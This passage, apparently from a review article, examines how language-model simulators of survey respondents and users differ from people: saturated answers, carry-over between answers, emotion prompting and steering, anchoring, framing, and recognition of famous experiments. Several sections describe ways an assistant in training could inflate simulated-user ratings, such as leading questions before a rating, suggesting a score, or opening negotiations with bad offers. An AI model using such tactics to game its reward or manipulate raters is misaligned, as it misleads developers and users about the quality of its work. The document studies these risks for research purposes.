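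A saturated model gives the same answer nearly every time, so asking it the same question repeatedly does not turn it into a population. More random sampling would vary the answers, but Kang points out that this variation is noise within one respondent, not a difference between respondents. A mixture of personas or of several models comes closer to a population, but errors in opposite directions can cancel and make the mixture look more human than any of its members.

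Even simulators with more varied answers can get the relations between answers wrong. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared role-playing with fine-tuning in Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, conservatives and women, and drew 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. The fine-tuned version, trained on what members of each group had written on Reddit, came closer to the human answers to individual questions. The role-playing version was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together across groups, but neither matched the human pattern. The study measured correlations between group averages, not order effects, but it suggests that a fine-tuned simulator could have accurate averages and still miss an order effect like the one in the dating and marriage studies.

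### How one answer carries over to the next

Kang's result could be peculiar to one four-billion-parameter model. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open-weight models from four families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. In the main version of the experiment, Armstrong told each model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, so these models were role-playing too.

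Each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups has six yes/no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Any two questions about the same thing, in a particular order, form a pair, so there are 30 pairs for each thing and 3,600 in all.

Armstrong does not compare the two orders of a pair. The experiment writes the first answer into the conversation as though the model had given it, "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and then asks the second question. The copies differ in that one word, so it must be the cause of any difference in what follows. The measure of the difference is the coupling:

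coupling = log-odds of yes to question 2 after "yes" to question 1 − log-odds of yes to question 2 after "no" to question 1

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. They are 0 at 50%, about 0.4 at 60%, 1.4 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%. If a model answers that chess is physically demanding with probability 80% after answering that it is a sport, and 60% after answering that it is not, the coupling is about 1 (1.4 minus 0.4). A positive coupling means that a yes to the first question makes a yes to the second more likely than a no would, and a negative coupling means the reverse.

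This scale still shows changes when a model is nearly certain. A change from 99% to 99.9% counts as 2.3, although anyone sampling the model's answers would hardly notice it. This sensitivity matters because near-certainty was common. Among the instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and act as assistants, the second answer on its own had a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of the test pairs. Saturation therefore also occurs outside Kang's model, although these tests used a similar format of short yes/no questions.

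Changing the answer to the first question moved the probability of answering yes to the second by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, at 71 points. The Clinton–Gore shifts of 7 and 8 points are in the same range, but they measure the effect of hearing the other question first, averaged over people who answered it either way. Armstrong collected no human answers, so these figures cannot be used to judge whether the models react too strongly.

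The direction of the coupling varied far more than its size. The coupling was positive for every pair in Qwen3-0.6B, 56% of pairs in Gemma-2-9B and only 19% in Llama-3.1-8B. A negative coupling can be reasonable, since someone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But all the models faced the same questions, so the logic of the questions can't explain why one model's second answer almost always shifted toward its first, while another's usually shifted away.

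Armstrong examined the models' internal states to find out where the difference arises. A language model represents each stretch of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Subtracting the list after "no" from the list after "yes" gives a direction, which shows how the internal state changes when the answer is "yes" instead of "no". Each question has its own direction, but within one model these directions share a large component, even across topics as different as foods and social groups.

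Most of the effect depends on that common direction. When Armstrong held the model's state along it at a typical value throughout a band of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left 75% to 106%. Coupling also tends to be higher between questions whose directions align more closely, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model.

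So an answer changes the model's state in much the same way whatever the topic, but that change affects answers to later questions differently. Armstrong measured this effect by adding a fixed amount of the common direction to the model's state and recording whether the second answer moved towards yes or no. Three models were available in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version. One of them, Qwen3-4B, has a second instruction-tuned release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is the model Kang tested.

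| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that respond in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 96% |

In all three families, the base model mostly followed its first answer, and instruction tuning made opposite responses more common. The last rows show that two releases built on the same base model differ more in their share of opposite responses than the two Mistral versions do. A developer who updates a simulator to a newer release may unknowingly reverse how it reacts to a preceding question.

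Changing the instructions alone can have the same result. Armstrong compared the survey prompt with an ordinary assistant prompt in six models. In five of them, much the same internal components carried the effect under both prompts. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% under the survey prompt to 81% under the assistant prompt. This matters for interpreting Kang's pilot, which tested only this model, the one whose order effects depended most on the prompt.

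Removing the common direction to eliminate order effects can also change the answers to questions asked on their own. In three of the 19 instruction-tuned models, even the gentler version of the procedure changed more than a fifth of those answers. People show carry-over too, so a faithful simulator should show as much as they do, but nobody has measured the human amount for these questions.

### Questions just before a rating

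An assistant in training can't control the rating form, but it can ask questions before the form appears. Suppose it shortens a report for a simulated user and then asks, "Is the deadline still in there?" The simulated user can truthfully answer "yes" even if the summary is otherwise poor. It then rates the conversation with that answer among its own earlier turns, much as in Armstrong's setup.

If a simulator's rating tends to match its earlier answers, asking about something that went well will probably raise the rating, and training will reinforce the habit of asking. The same question may lower the rating of a simulator that reacts against its earlier answers, and training will then discourage the question, even though checking whether a deadline was met can be useful to a real person. Neither reaction is much evidence of how the question affects people, whose ratings might move a little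 in either direction.

This is an inference from experiments on yes/no answers that the experimenter inserted. A simulated user writes its own answers and then often chooses a rating from 1 to 10, and neither Kang nor Armstrong measured how much a leading question changes such a rating. The effect could be weaker, because a long conversation gives the model much more information than a single word does. It could also be stronger if the model gives nearly equal probability to a 7 and an 8.

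For an LLM judge, the "yes" in the transcript is the user's answer, not its own. The judge may still give that answer too much weight, but Armstrong's result is not evidence of this. If a developer uses one model for both roles with different prompts, the simulated user and the judge could even react in opposite directions, as the example of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 suggests.

When a form asks for several ratings, one answer can influence the next. Suppose a simulator rates helpfulness first and overall satisfaction second, and its satisfaction rating is 40% a copy of the helpfulness rating and 60% its own judgment. A developer who averages the two ratings then gives helpfulness a weight of 70% and satisfaction 30%, instead of 50% each. Training would favor helpfulness over everything else that makes a user satisfied, and the developer couldn't tell from the scores.

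A developer can measure all this before training begins. The simulator rates a set of finished conversations as they are, then with a leading question answered "yes", and then with the same question answered "no". Repeating the ratings with the options reversed and the labels exchanged would separate a reaction to the question from a preference for a position or a letter. The developer has to use the exact model and prompt of the training run and have people rate the same versions of the conversations for comparison.

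## Mood effects: the same case with an emotion added

Experimenters can reverse a list of answers in the same way for a person and a language model, but mood is harder to match. They can show a person a sad film and then ask about something else. With a model, they have to add the emotion to either the input text or the activations, the numbers that make up the model's internal state.

Experimenters have added emotion in three ways. Some write it into the case that the model rates, so that "I cancelled the party" becomes "Feeling sad, I cancelled the party". Others instruct the model to feel something, for example by telling it to pretend to be angry. Others leave the text unchanged and alter the model's activations, which is called steering. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) divides the research into emotion prompting and emotion steering, so emotion prompting covers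 both of the first two methods. Research on mood effects needs to separate them, because an emotion in the case belongs to a character in the text, while an instruction gives it to the rater.

None of these methods quite reproduces a person's mood. The students in the weather study felt the mood themselves, it had nothing to do with their lives as a whole, and they didn't notice its source. An instruction states both the feeling and its source. Steering leaves no trace in the text, so it is the closest analogue in theory, but the numbers it adds may change much besides emotion.

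### Emotional words in the case

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only situations without broad moral agreement. For each one, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion from a list of twelve and inserted them with one of four templates: "Feeling [emotion], ...", "Out of [emotion], ...", "In my [emotion], ...", or an adverb such as "angrily". In one pair, a parent cuts off a teenage daughter's internet access, feeling relief in one version and sadness in the other. No version explains why the narrator feels that way.

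Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change in rating from the version without an emotion. Its last two columns leave out relief and remorse, whose effects often went against the general pattern.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Positive, without relief | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +1.24 | −1.46 |
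| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +1.24 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.90 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +1.01 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | – | – |

Adding one emotion word to the case shifted Qwen-3-8B's ratings by about a fifth of the scale. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest models in the set, shifted by less than a quarter of a point on average.

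Those averages are small partly because some shifts cancel out. When remorse is excluded, GPT-5.1's average reaction to negative emotions doubles. Gemini-3-Flash's shifts have a standard deviation of 1.1 points across situations, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B's. The stronger models may still react to emotional words, but in a less consistent direction. Some of this variation may be randomness in the ratings.

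Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse makes an act more acceptable because it shows that the narrator recognizes the wrong, and that relief makes it less acceptable because it implies that the narrator expected trouble.

For training, a change in the order of the ratings matters more than a change in their level. Saim and Jiang tested for a change in order with 1,008 claims from a second dataset, arranged in sets of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one set, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner, which is reasonable on their anniversary but not after the narrator has cheated on him. The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims in a set, so a uniform shift in the ratings would not have changed their order.

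A negative emotion reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in 20% of the sets for Llama-3.1-8B, 4% for Gemini-3-Flash and 3% for GPT-5.1. These percentages may be a little high, because the formula counts a tie as a reversal and a model that rates two claims almost equally might swap them anyway if it rated them again. Still, in the weaker models a shared emotion clearly doesn't cancel out the way a shared level bias does.

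### What the human comparison can support

Saim and Jiang had four annotators rate a random 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions, which gave 1,200 ratings. They conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, since the average human rating rose slightly with both kinds of emotion.

Four annotators are too few to establish this. With a negative emotion added, their average ratings changed by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. The human rise of 0.25 comes almost entirely from one annotator, and without that person it is 0.04. The results for single emotions are even less reliable, because each negative emotion appeared in only about 17 of the 100 situations. With anger added, the annotators' changes ranged from a drop of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6. With remorse added, all four found the acts more acceptable, as did most of the models.

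When the human effect is this close to zero, the difference between the model's effect and the human effect is a better guide than the effect ratio. Leaving out the fourth annotator changes Qwen-3-8B's ratio for negative emotions from −4.6 to about −27, but changes the difference only from −1.40 to −1.19 points. Qwen-3-8B seems to overreact by about a point. For positive emotions, GPT-5.1's effect (+0.12) is so close to the human effect (+0.20) that data from four annotators can't show whether GPT-5.1 understates it.

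Earlier evidence from the same forum suggested the opposite. As Saim and Jiang note, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found that models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on for their verdicts.

The prompt may have enlarged the models' shifts. It showed all three versions together, with instructions to rate each one independently, but also to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added" and to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. A model that follows instructions could reasonably infer that the ratings should change. Simulated users normally rate conversations without such a hint.

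### Whose feeling it is

Saim and Jiang present their experiment as a test of affect-as-information, another name for the mood-as-information theory behind the weather study. But that theory is about the feelings of the person who judges, and the feelings in their experiment are the narrator's.

The narrator's feelings are often relevant, too. "Out of compassion" states a motive, and a reader can reasonably be more forgiving of an act because of it, whereas a student who is less satisfied with life because it is raining is probably making a mistake. Saim and Jiang's explanations of remorse and relief also treat the emotion as evidence about the narrator. Their experiment therefore measures how sensitive models are to emotional words in the material rather than a mood effect.

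This sensitivity matters most for an LLM judge, because its input can include a user's "Thank you, I was dreading this," much as the input to Saim and Jiang's models described a narrator's relief.

Other experiments also put the emotion in the text. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) describes a test of six commercial models with and without distress in the user's turns, keeping the key facts the same. Distress raised the models' average endorsement score from 27.9 to 41.8, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was large in Google's models and not significant in Claude Opus. By contrast, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings in the user's voice usually changed average benchmark accuracy only slightly. Emotional text may matter more for questions of judgment than for questions with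 a right answer, but the two studies also differ in many other ways.

*Outraged AI* (2025) compares 4,068 simulated participants with people in decisions about punishing unfairness. Outrage there is the rater's own emotion, but it is a reaction to the thing being judged, like a customer's anger at a chatbot that lost their booking, so it is not a mood.

*Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) comes closer to a true test of the rater's mood. It randomly assigned 517 people to a happy, sad or neutral film clip, then asked them to rate their current feelings on a nine-point scale. To test mood effects, an experimenter would add a step in which everyone rates the same unrelated conversation.

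For a simulated user, the film can be replaced with an event unrelated to the conversation, such as a bus breaking down that morning. The control is an uneventful bus ride described at the same length. The conversation must be the same word for word in both conditions, and the rating question must not mention feelings. The experimenter also has to check that the simulator's reported mood changed. Asking people about a feeling can remove its effect by drawing their attention to its source, but with a model the experimenter can avoid this by asking a separate copy. A final version would add an aside about the bus just before the rating, like the interviewer's aside about the weather.

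### Telling a model what to feel

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared instruction with steering on the same tasks. Norbert Schwarz, who ran the weather study with Clore, is a co-author. Most of the results come from Qwen-3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The instruction told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and listed typical thoughts, such as not feeling safe. For steering, Tak and colleagues used texts labeled by emotion to find a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, fearful text from neutral text. They added an adjustable amount of that direction at every word, much as Armstrong did with the direction from "no" to "yes".

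The new study compared its results on each task with those of earlier human experiments, mainly by the direction of the effect. It had no human participants, so it supports only a rough comparison of effect sizes.

| Task and emotion | Earlier finding in people | Model instructed to feel it | Model steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble or sure amount, fear | Fewer gambles | Almost no gambles, whatever the payoff | Fewer gambles, but more as the payoff improves |
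| Gamble with a possible loss, fear | Losses weigh more | Rejects every gamble | Needs a larger gain before accepting |
| Known or unknown odds, sadness | Weaker preference for known odds | Slightly stronger preference | Weaker preference |
| Welfare payments, anger | Lower payments | No consistent change | Higher payments |
| Welfare payments, sadness | Higher payments | No consistent change | Higher payments |

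Without an emotion added, the model chose the option with the higher average payoff. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. When told to feel even mild fear, it never gambled. Fear makes people gamble less too, but they still take a bet that is good enough. Because the model stopped gambling entirely, the effect is saturated and an effect ratio would mean little.

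Policy support is the measure most similar to the ratings that simulated users give. The model read arguments for a policy and gave a single rating of support. The rating was higher with sadness added than with anger, whether the argument stressed sad or infuriating consequences. An earlier experiment found much the same in people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, while people who do were most persuaded by arguments that matched their emotion.

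When the model was told to be afraid, it wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to pretend, discussed what fear does to people, and concluded that a frightened person would want certainty. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model is applying a popular theory of emotion. The steered model's reasoning, by contrast, was emotional in tone. In one example, it repeatedly lost track of the question and wrote that it was shaking.

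A developer who writes "you are frustrated" into a persona may therefore get ratings that reflect what people believe frustration does, as with the belief about rainy days.

Tak and colleagues also point out that an instruction makes the source of the feeling explicit, which weakens the feeling's effect on judgment in people. The instructed model instead based its decision on the feeling, which looks more like following an instruction than like a mood effect.

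### Steering and the random control

Steering doesn't require telling the model to act out an emotion, and in Tak and colleagues' gambling tasks its effects were smaller and more human-like. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tested steering on a wider range of models and found its effects less reliable. They steered 23 models of up to about four billion parameters, using directions derived from people's descriptions of events that had made them angry, happy, afraid, disgusted, sad or surprised. The models then made decisions in seven kinds of economic game.

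The human reference was a review of earlier experiments, which gave an expected direction for each emotion in each game: +1 for an increase in the behavior, −1 for a decrease and 0 for little or no effect. Lin and colleagues used two measures:

drift = average of |steered decision − neutral decision| ÷ range of possible decisions

aligned drift = average of expected direction × (steered decision − neutral decision) ÷ range of possible decisions

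If steering a model towards fear lowers the amount it entrusts to a partner from 50 to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, the drift is 0.2. According to the review, fear should reduce trust, so the aligned drift is also 0.2. If the amount rose to 70 instead, the aligned drift would be −0.2.

Under emotional steering, Llama-3.2-1B had a drift of 0.346 but an aligned drift of only 0.039 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Lin and colleagues also steered each model in a random direction, which gave Llama-3.2-1B a drift of 0.349 and an aligned drift of −0.004. In the other models, too, random steering moved decisions about as far as emotional steering did. The size of a shift is no evidence that emotion caused it, since any disturbance of that strength seems to have a similar effect.

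The emotional directions carried some information, because aligned drift was usually higher with them than with random steering. But no model's aligned drift averaged more than 0.074 under the same conditions. The highest possible score is also low, because almost half of the combinations of game and emotion have no clear expected effect, according to the review.

The best results came from a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Several models rejected more offers, as people do. But according to the review, anger, disgust, fear and sadness should all increase rejections, so a model that became harsher whenever steering disrupted it would also score well.

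It is also unclear how often the models reached the intended state. Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in the Qwen2.5 models and asked which emotion the model felt. At the most effective strength for each emotion, steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer in 29 of 88 layers, and steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer in 7. The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, so the steering may have worked better there.

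Tak and colleagues tuned the layers and the strength for each model and Lin and colleagues did not, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Reasoning increased drift in 18 of the 23 models, so having a simulated user reason before it rates may not make its ratings steadier.

### An unrelated scene

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) uses a method closer to the way psychologists induce moods. Each model wrote about 100 words on an imagined event that would cause an emotion, without naming the emotion. In one scene, a friend unfairly loses a job while colleagues look on in silence. The experimenters placed the scene in the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling, and the model then played an unrelated card game.

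In this game, the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws repeatedly from four decks. Two decks pay more per draw but lose money in the long run, and the player has to learn this from wins and losses. Ho and colleagues took their human reference from De Vries and colleagues (2008), who found that happy people improved quickly early in the game, while sad people improved more gradually.

The models showed no reliable effect of this kind. Ho and colleagues tested four models with three designs for keeping track of the game, and concentrated on anger, which produced the most consistent scenes. Almost no score differences between angry and neutral games were significant. Anger changed how soon some models settled on a deck, but not in a consistent direction. With the simplest design, Qwen2.5-7B settled about 11 rounds earlier in angry games, while GPT-oss-20b settled later.

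The result counts against a large average effect but doesn't rule out a small one. Each comparison used 18 matched pairs of games, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A comparison of that size would almost certainly miss an effect as small as 0.15, the current human estimate for life satisfaction.

The scenes may also have failed to induce the intended mood in the model. Three people who read 80 of the scenes named the intended emotion 95% of the time, and models rated the scenes as clearly emotional. But these checks tested only the emotion expressed in the text, not whether the model playing the game was in any particular state.

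Together with the instructed fear in *Sparks of Rationality*, this suggests that how an emotion enters the prompt matters more than which emotion it is. An instruction to be afraid ended gambling altogether, while a vivid scene without an instruction had little consistent effect. The tasks and models differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds for ratings, a simulated user told "you are angry" would overstate the effect of mood, while one given only a description of a bad morning might show almost none.

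### Rating feelings one at a time or together

Even without any induced mood, models' ratings of feelings depend heavily on what else is in the context. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models rated a single outcome per prompt, a sequence of outcomes with their earlier answers visible, or all 40 outcomes in one reply.

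They described the ratings with a curve:

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the strength of feeling about £1, and ρ describes how the feeling grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, £10 feels ten times as good as £1. If ρ is close to 0, all gains feel about equally good. Two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, did the task in all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | ρ | Feeling about £10 compared with £1 |
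|---|---|---|
| One outcome per prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times as strong |
| In sequence, earlier ratings visible | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times as strong |
| All outcomes in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times as strong |

A similar task with percentage changes in share prices gave the same order. The reply format may explain part of the jump in the last row, since a model may spread its numbers out simply because it is writing 40 of them in a list. The sequential ratings became more proportional even though the model still gave one answer per prompt.

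Marks and Vollberg tested no people, so the human comparison relies on earlier research. People's judgments also become more sensitive to amounts when they see the options side by side, so the direction of the change is human-like. Its size is harder to judge because the classic human estimate of ρ, 0.88, comes from people's choices rather than their feelings.

The models differ more clearly from people in how they rate gains and losses. Marks and Vollberg adapted an experiment in which people rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine chat models they tested with single outcomes reacted more strongly to gains. Gemini-3-flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at only about −26. This imbalance mostly disappeared when the models could compare outcomes, whereas comparing outcomes, as in a choice between gambles, leads people to weigh losses more heavily than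 gains.

A simulated user normally rates one conversation without seeing others. If its ratings behave like the single ratings of money, a slightly helpful conversation and an excellent one will get similar scores, and the scores in a training group of five may nearly tie. Rating all five in one prompt would probably spread the scores, but real users don't see the alternatives. Some developers use an emotion score as a reward, which the simulator updates after every turn. This is more like the sequential arrangement.

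The arrangement also has to match when an experimenter compares simulators with people. Suppose a simulator rates each conversation in a fresh prompt, while each human participant rates twenty in a row and remembers the earlier ones. Part of any difference between them would then come from the procedure, and an experimenter relying on the effect ratio would wrongly attribute that part to the simulator.

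## Priming, anchoring and framing: whether the model recognises the experiment

The text that language models learn from describes many of psychology's best-known experiments, including how the participants behaved. In Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter choose the same wrong line as the match for a reference line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gives three reasons why a model might also go along. The model may give way to majorities in general, it may identify the experiment and act as a participant is supposed to, or it may reproduce memorized results. Only a general tendency to follow majorities would carry over to a simulated user rating an ordinary chat.

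### The same task with and without its name

To separate these explanations, Bose built the PsyAgentBench benchmark, which runs each experiment in several versions. The prompt names the experiment in the named version and presents the same task as a routine exercise in the blind version. The content is either the textbook original or an invented equivalent, such as strings of symbols in place of lines. Bose also gives the model a warm and cooperative persona, a skeptical one that is comfortable disagreeing with others, or no persona. The published data cover 41,904 trials from seven experiments.

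Three models did the conformity task, but all the other results come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The table shows how that model behaved without a persona. The human figures are from earlier research, since Bose tested no people.

| Effect | People | Blind, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
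| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the blind conformity task, gpt-oss-120B ignored five scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment, the model agreed with them in 83% of trials with the textbook lines, sometimes after writing down the correct answer. Two Llama models rarely conformed even then. When Bose added the cooperative persona to the named version, Llama-3.3-70B conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines but 4% with the invented symbols. The difference looks like recall of a particular experiment, although the Llama models also had more trouble matching the symbols.

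Framing is the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the textbook case, people choose between two programs to fight a deadly disease, and they prefer a certain result to a gamble more often when the description counts lives saved than when it counts deaths. The table gives the difference between the shares choosing the certain result under the two descriptions. In the blind version, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain result under both descriptions. In the named version, it did so 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses. The effect was even larger in an invented story about a logistics failure (0.79, compared with 0.62 for the disease), so the model was not just repeating a memorized percentage. It may have learned in general terms what a framing experiment should show. However, each kind of content had only one scenario, so the difference in effect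 size may come from the stories themselves.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can also work as an instruction. If a prompt mentions the "Asch conformity experiment", a model may treat the word "conformity" as a request to conform. Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name for the experiment to see whether its behavior follows the name or the task, but has not yet run that test.

The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of the money already spent on it, did not appear under any condition. But the scenarios described continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective, which made the sensible answer obvious.

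### Known facts and invented quantities

Anchoring depended on what the model knew, not on whether the prompt named the experiment. In a typical test, the experimenter asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 kilometers and then asks for an estimate of its length. The anchoring index is 0 if the suggested number has no influence on the estimate and 1 if the estimate shifts by as much as the suggested number does. On general-knowledge questions, the index for gpt-oss-120B was exactly 0 with every persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01.

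Bose points out that copying the anchor may be reasonable when it is the only information available. But the model either copies the anchor or ignores it, whereas people who know roughly how long a river is still shift their estimates partway toward the anchor.

Satisfaction with a conversation falls between a known fact and an invented quantity, because the simulated user has the whole conversation as evidence but no correct number to recall. Suppose the assistant remarks that most people give a session like this a 9. The remark will have no effect if the simulator treats satisfaction like a known fact, but will pull the rating close to 9 if it treats satisfaction like an invented quantity. Nobody has tested this, so any prediction is conjecture. The result may also depend on the conversation, since a failed booking leaves less room for influence than a chat about career plans.

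One haggling experiment measured satisfaction after anchoring, although the anchor was a price and not a rating. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell second-hand goods to another. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. Both models then filled in a 16-question satisfaction survey written for human negotiators.

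The high opening price led simulated buyers to accept worse deals. Takenami and colleagues scored each deal so that 1 means the buyer paid its target price and 0 means it paid the most it should accept. With Llama 3 on both sides, the buyer's score fell from 0.42 to −0.21, and with GPT-4o it fell from −0.04 to −0.41. Yet in all four models tested, the buyer's average satisfaction with the outcome changed by 0.05 points or less on a seven-point scale. In one case, a buyer hoping to rent an apartment for $1,530 agreed to pay $2,150 after an opening offer of $2,550, and $2,450 after an opening offer of $2,750. It rated the process as more satisfying in the second negotiation, possibly because it had talked the seller down from a higher opening price.

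An assistant trained on such ratings would not be penalised for opening with a bad offer and then conceding, and might even be rewarded for it. Takenami and colleagues had no human participants, but they cite earlier research in which people's satisfaction with a negotiation also diverged from what they gained, so the tactic might work on people too.

### Effects that need a label

Nobody tells a simulated user in training that it is in a framing experiment. If other models behave like gpt-oss-120B, effects that appear only when the experiment is named will be missing from training. The assistant would then gain nothing by describing a partial success as "eight of ten files recovered" instead of "two files lost", even if the wording matters to people. A developer who had checked the simulator with a named textbook test would expect the assistant to gain from the first wording. The named result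 of 0.62 is 1.2 times the human figure of 0.50, while the blind result is 0.04 times the human figure.

A model may recognise a famous experiment even when the prompt doesn't name it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 studies that used groups of language models to simulate social behaviour. Given the instructions from these studies, six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, correctly identified what was being tested in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 84% for classic games such as dividing a sum of money, and 48% for studies of social cognition. Earlier models averaged 50.8% in a pilot, but it covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may reflect the choice of studies.

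One simulation reviewed in *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests that models sometimes act on their knowledge of an experiment, rather than only naming it when asked. The simulation tested balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two friends will share enemies. When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, some agents cited the theory in their reasoning, and 61% of the groups of three ended up balanced. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34%. This second version also gave the agents more varied personalities, which accounts for part of the drop.

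PsyAgentBench, however, is evidence that recognition doesn't always produce the expected behaviour. The textbook line task is among the most recognisable in psychology, yet none of the three models conformed when the prompt left out its name. An ordinary customer-service chat followed by a rating looks much less like a famous experiment, so recognition is probably a bigger problem for tests of simulators than for training with them.

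### When the persona decides the answer

Bose's persona sentences sometimes affected responses more than the experimental manipulation did, which Bose calls persona dominance. The skeptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models and reversed the framing effect in the named version, from 0.62 to −0.32 on the textbook story. In a test of reciprocity, another participant either did or didn't do the model a favor, then made a burdensome request. The model always agreed with the cooperative persona and almost never with the skeptical one, whether or not it had received the favor.

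A simulated user with a strong persona could fail in the same way. If a user described as "impatient and hard to please" rates every conversation 3, no mood or context effect can appear. The assistant can't learn from its good work either, because all its scores are tied. The wording of the personas probably contributed to Bose's result, since telling a model that it "values group harmony" is close to instructing it to cooperate.

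Another experiment failed because repeated answers from one model do not vary as a population's answers do. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Experimenters measure this false-consensus effect by comparing each person's estimate with the actual share. Repeated runs of gpt-oss-120B mostly gave the same preference, so the actual share was extremely high, while the model's estimates were more moderate, as they would be for a human population. The model therefore seemed to underestimate agreement by 4 to 19 points, the reverse of the human effect. Bose calls this population collapse and attributes the reversal to the lack of variety, not to how the model estimates other people's preferences.

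Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, had already found extremely uniform answers from GPT-3.5. They ran about 1,000 simulated participants through each of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published experiments with people. They could not analyze six of the studies because nearly every simulated participant gave the same answer to a central question, even on politics or moral dilemmas. They call this the "correct answer" effect, and it is an example of the saturation found in later models. In one study, 99.6% of simulated participants identified as politically conservative, but 99.3% identified as liberal when the options were reversed. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in tests of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen models.

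Three of the remaining eight studies reproduced the original effect. One of the five that did not was the question-order experiment by Schwarz, Strack and Mai on relationship and life satisfaction. Question order made almost no difference to the correlation between the two answers in either Many Labs 2 or GPT-3.5, so the model was closer to the later human result than to the original. But the correlation itself was wrong in GPT-3.5. It was negative, meaning that higher relationship satisfaction went with lower life satisfaction.

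### Replication rates and inflated effects

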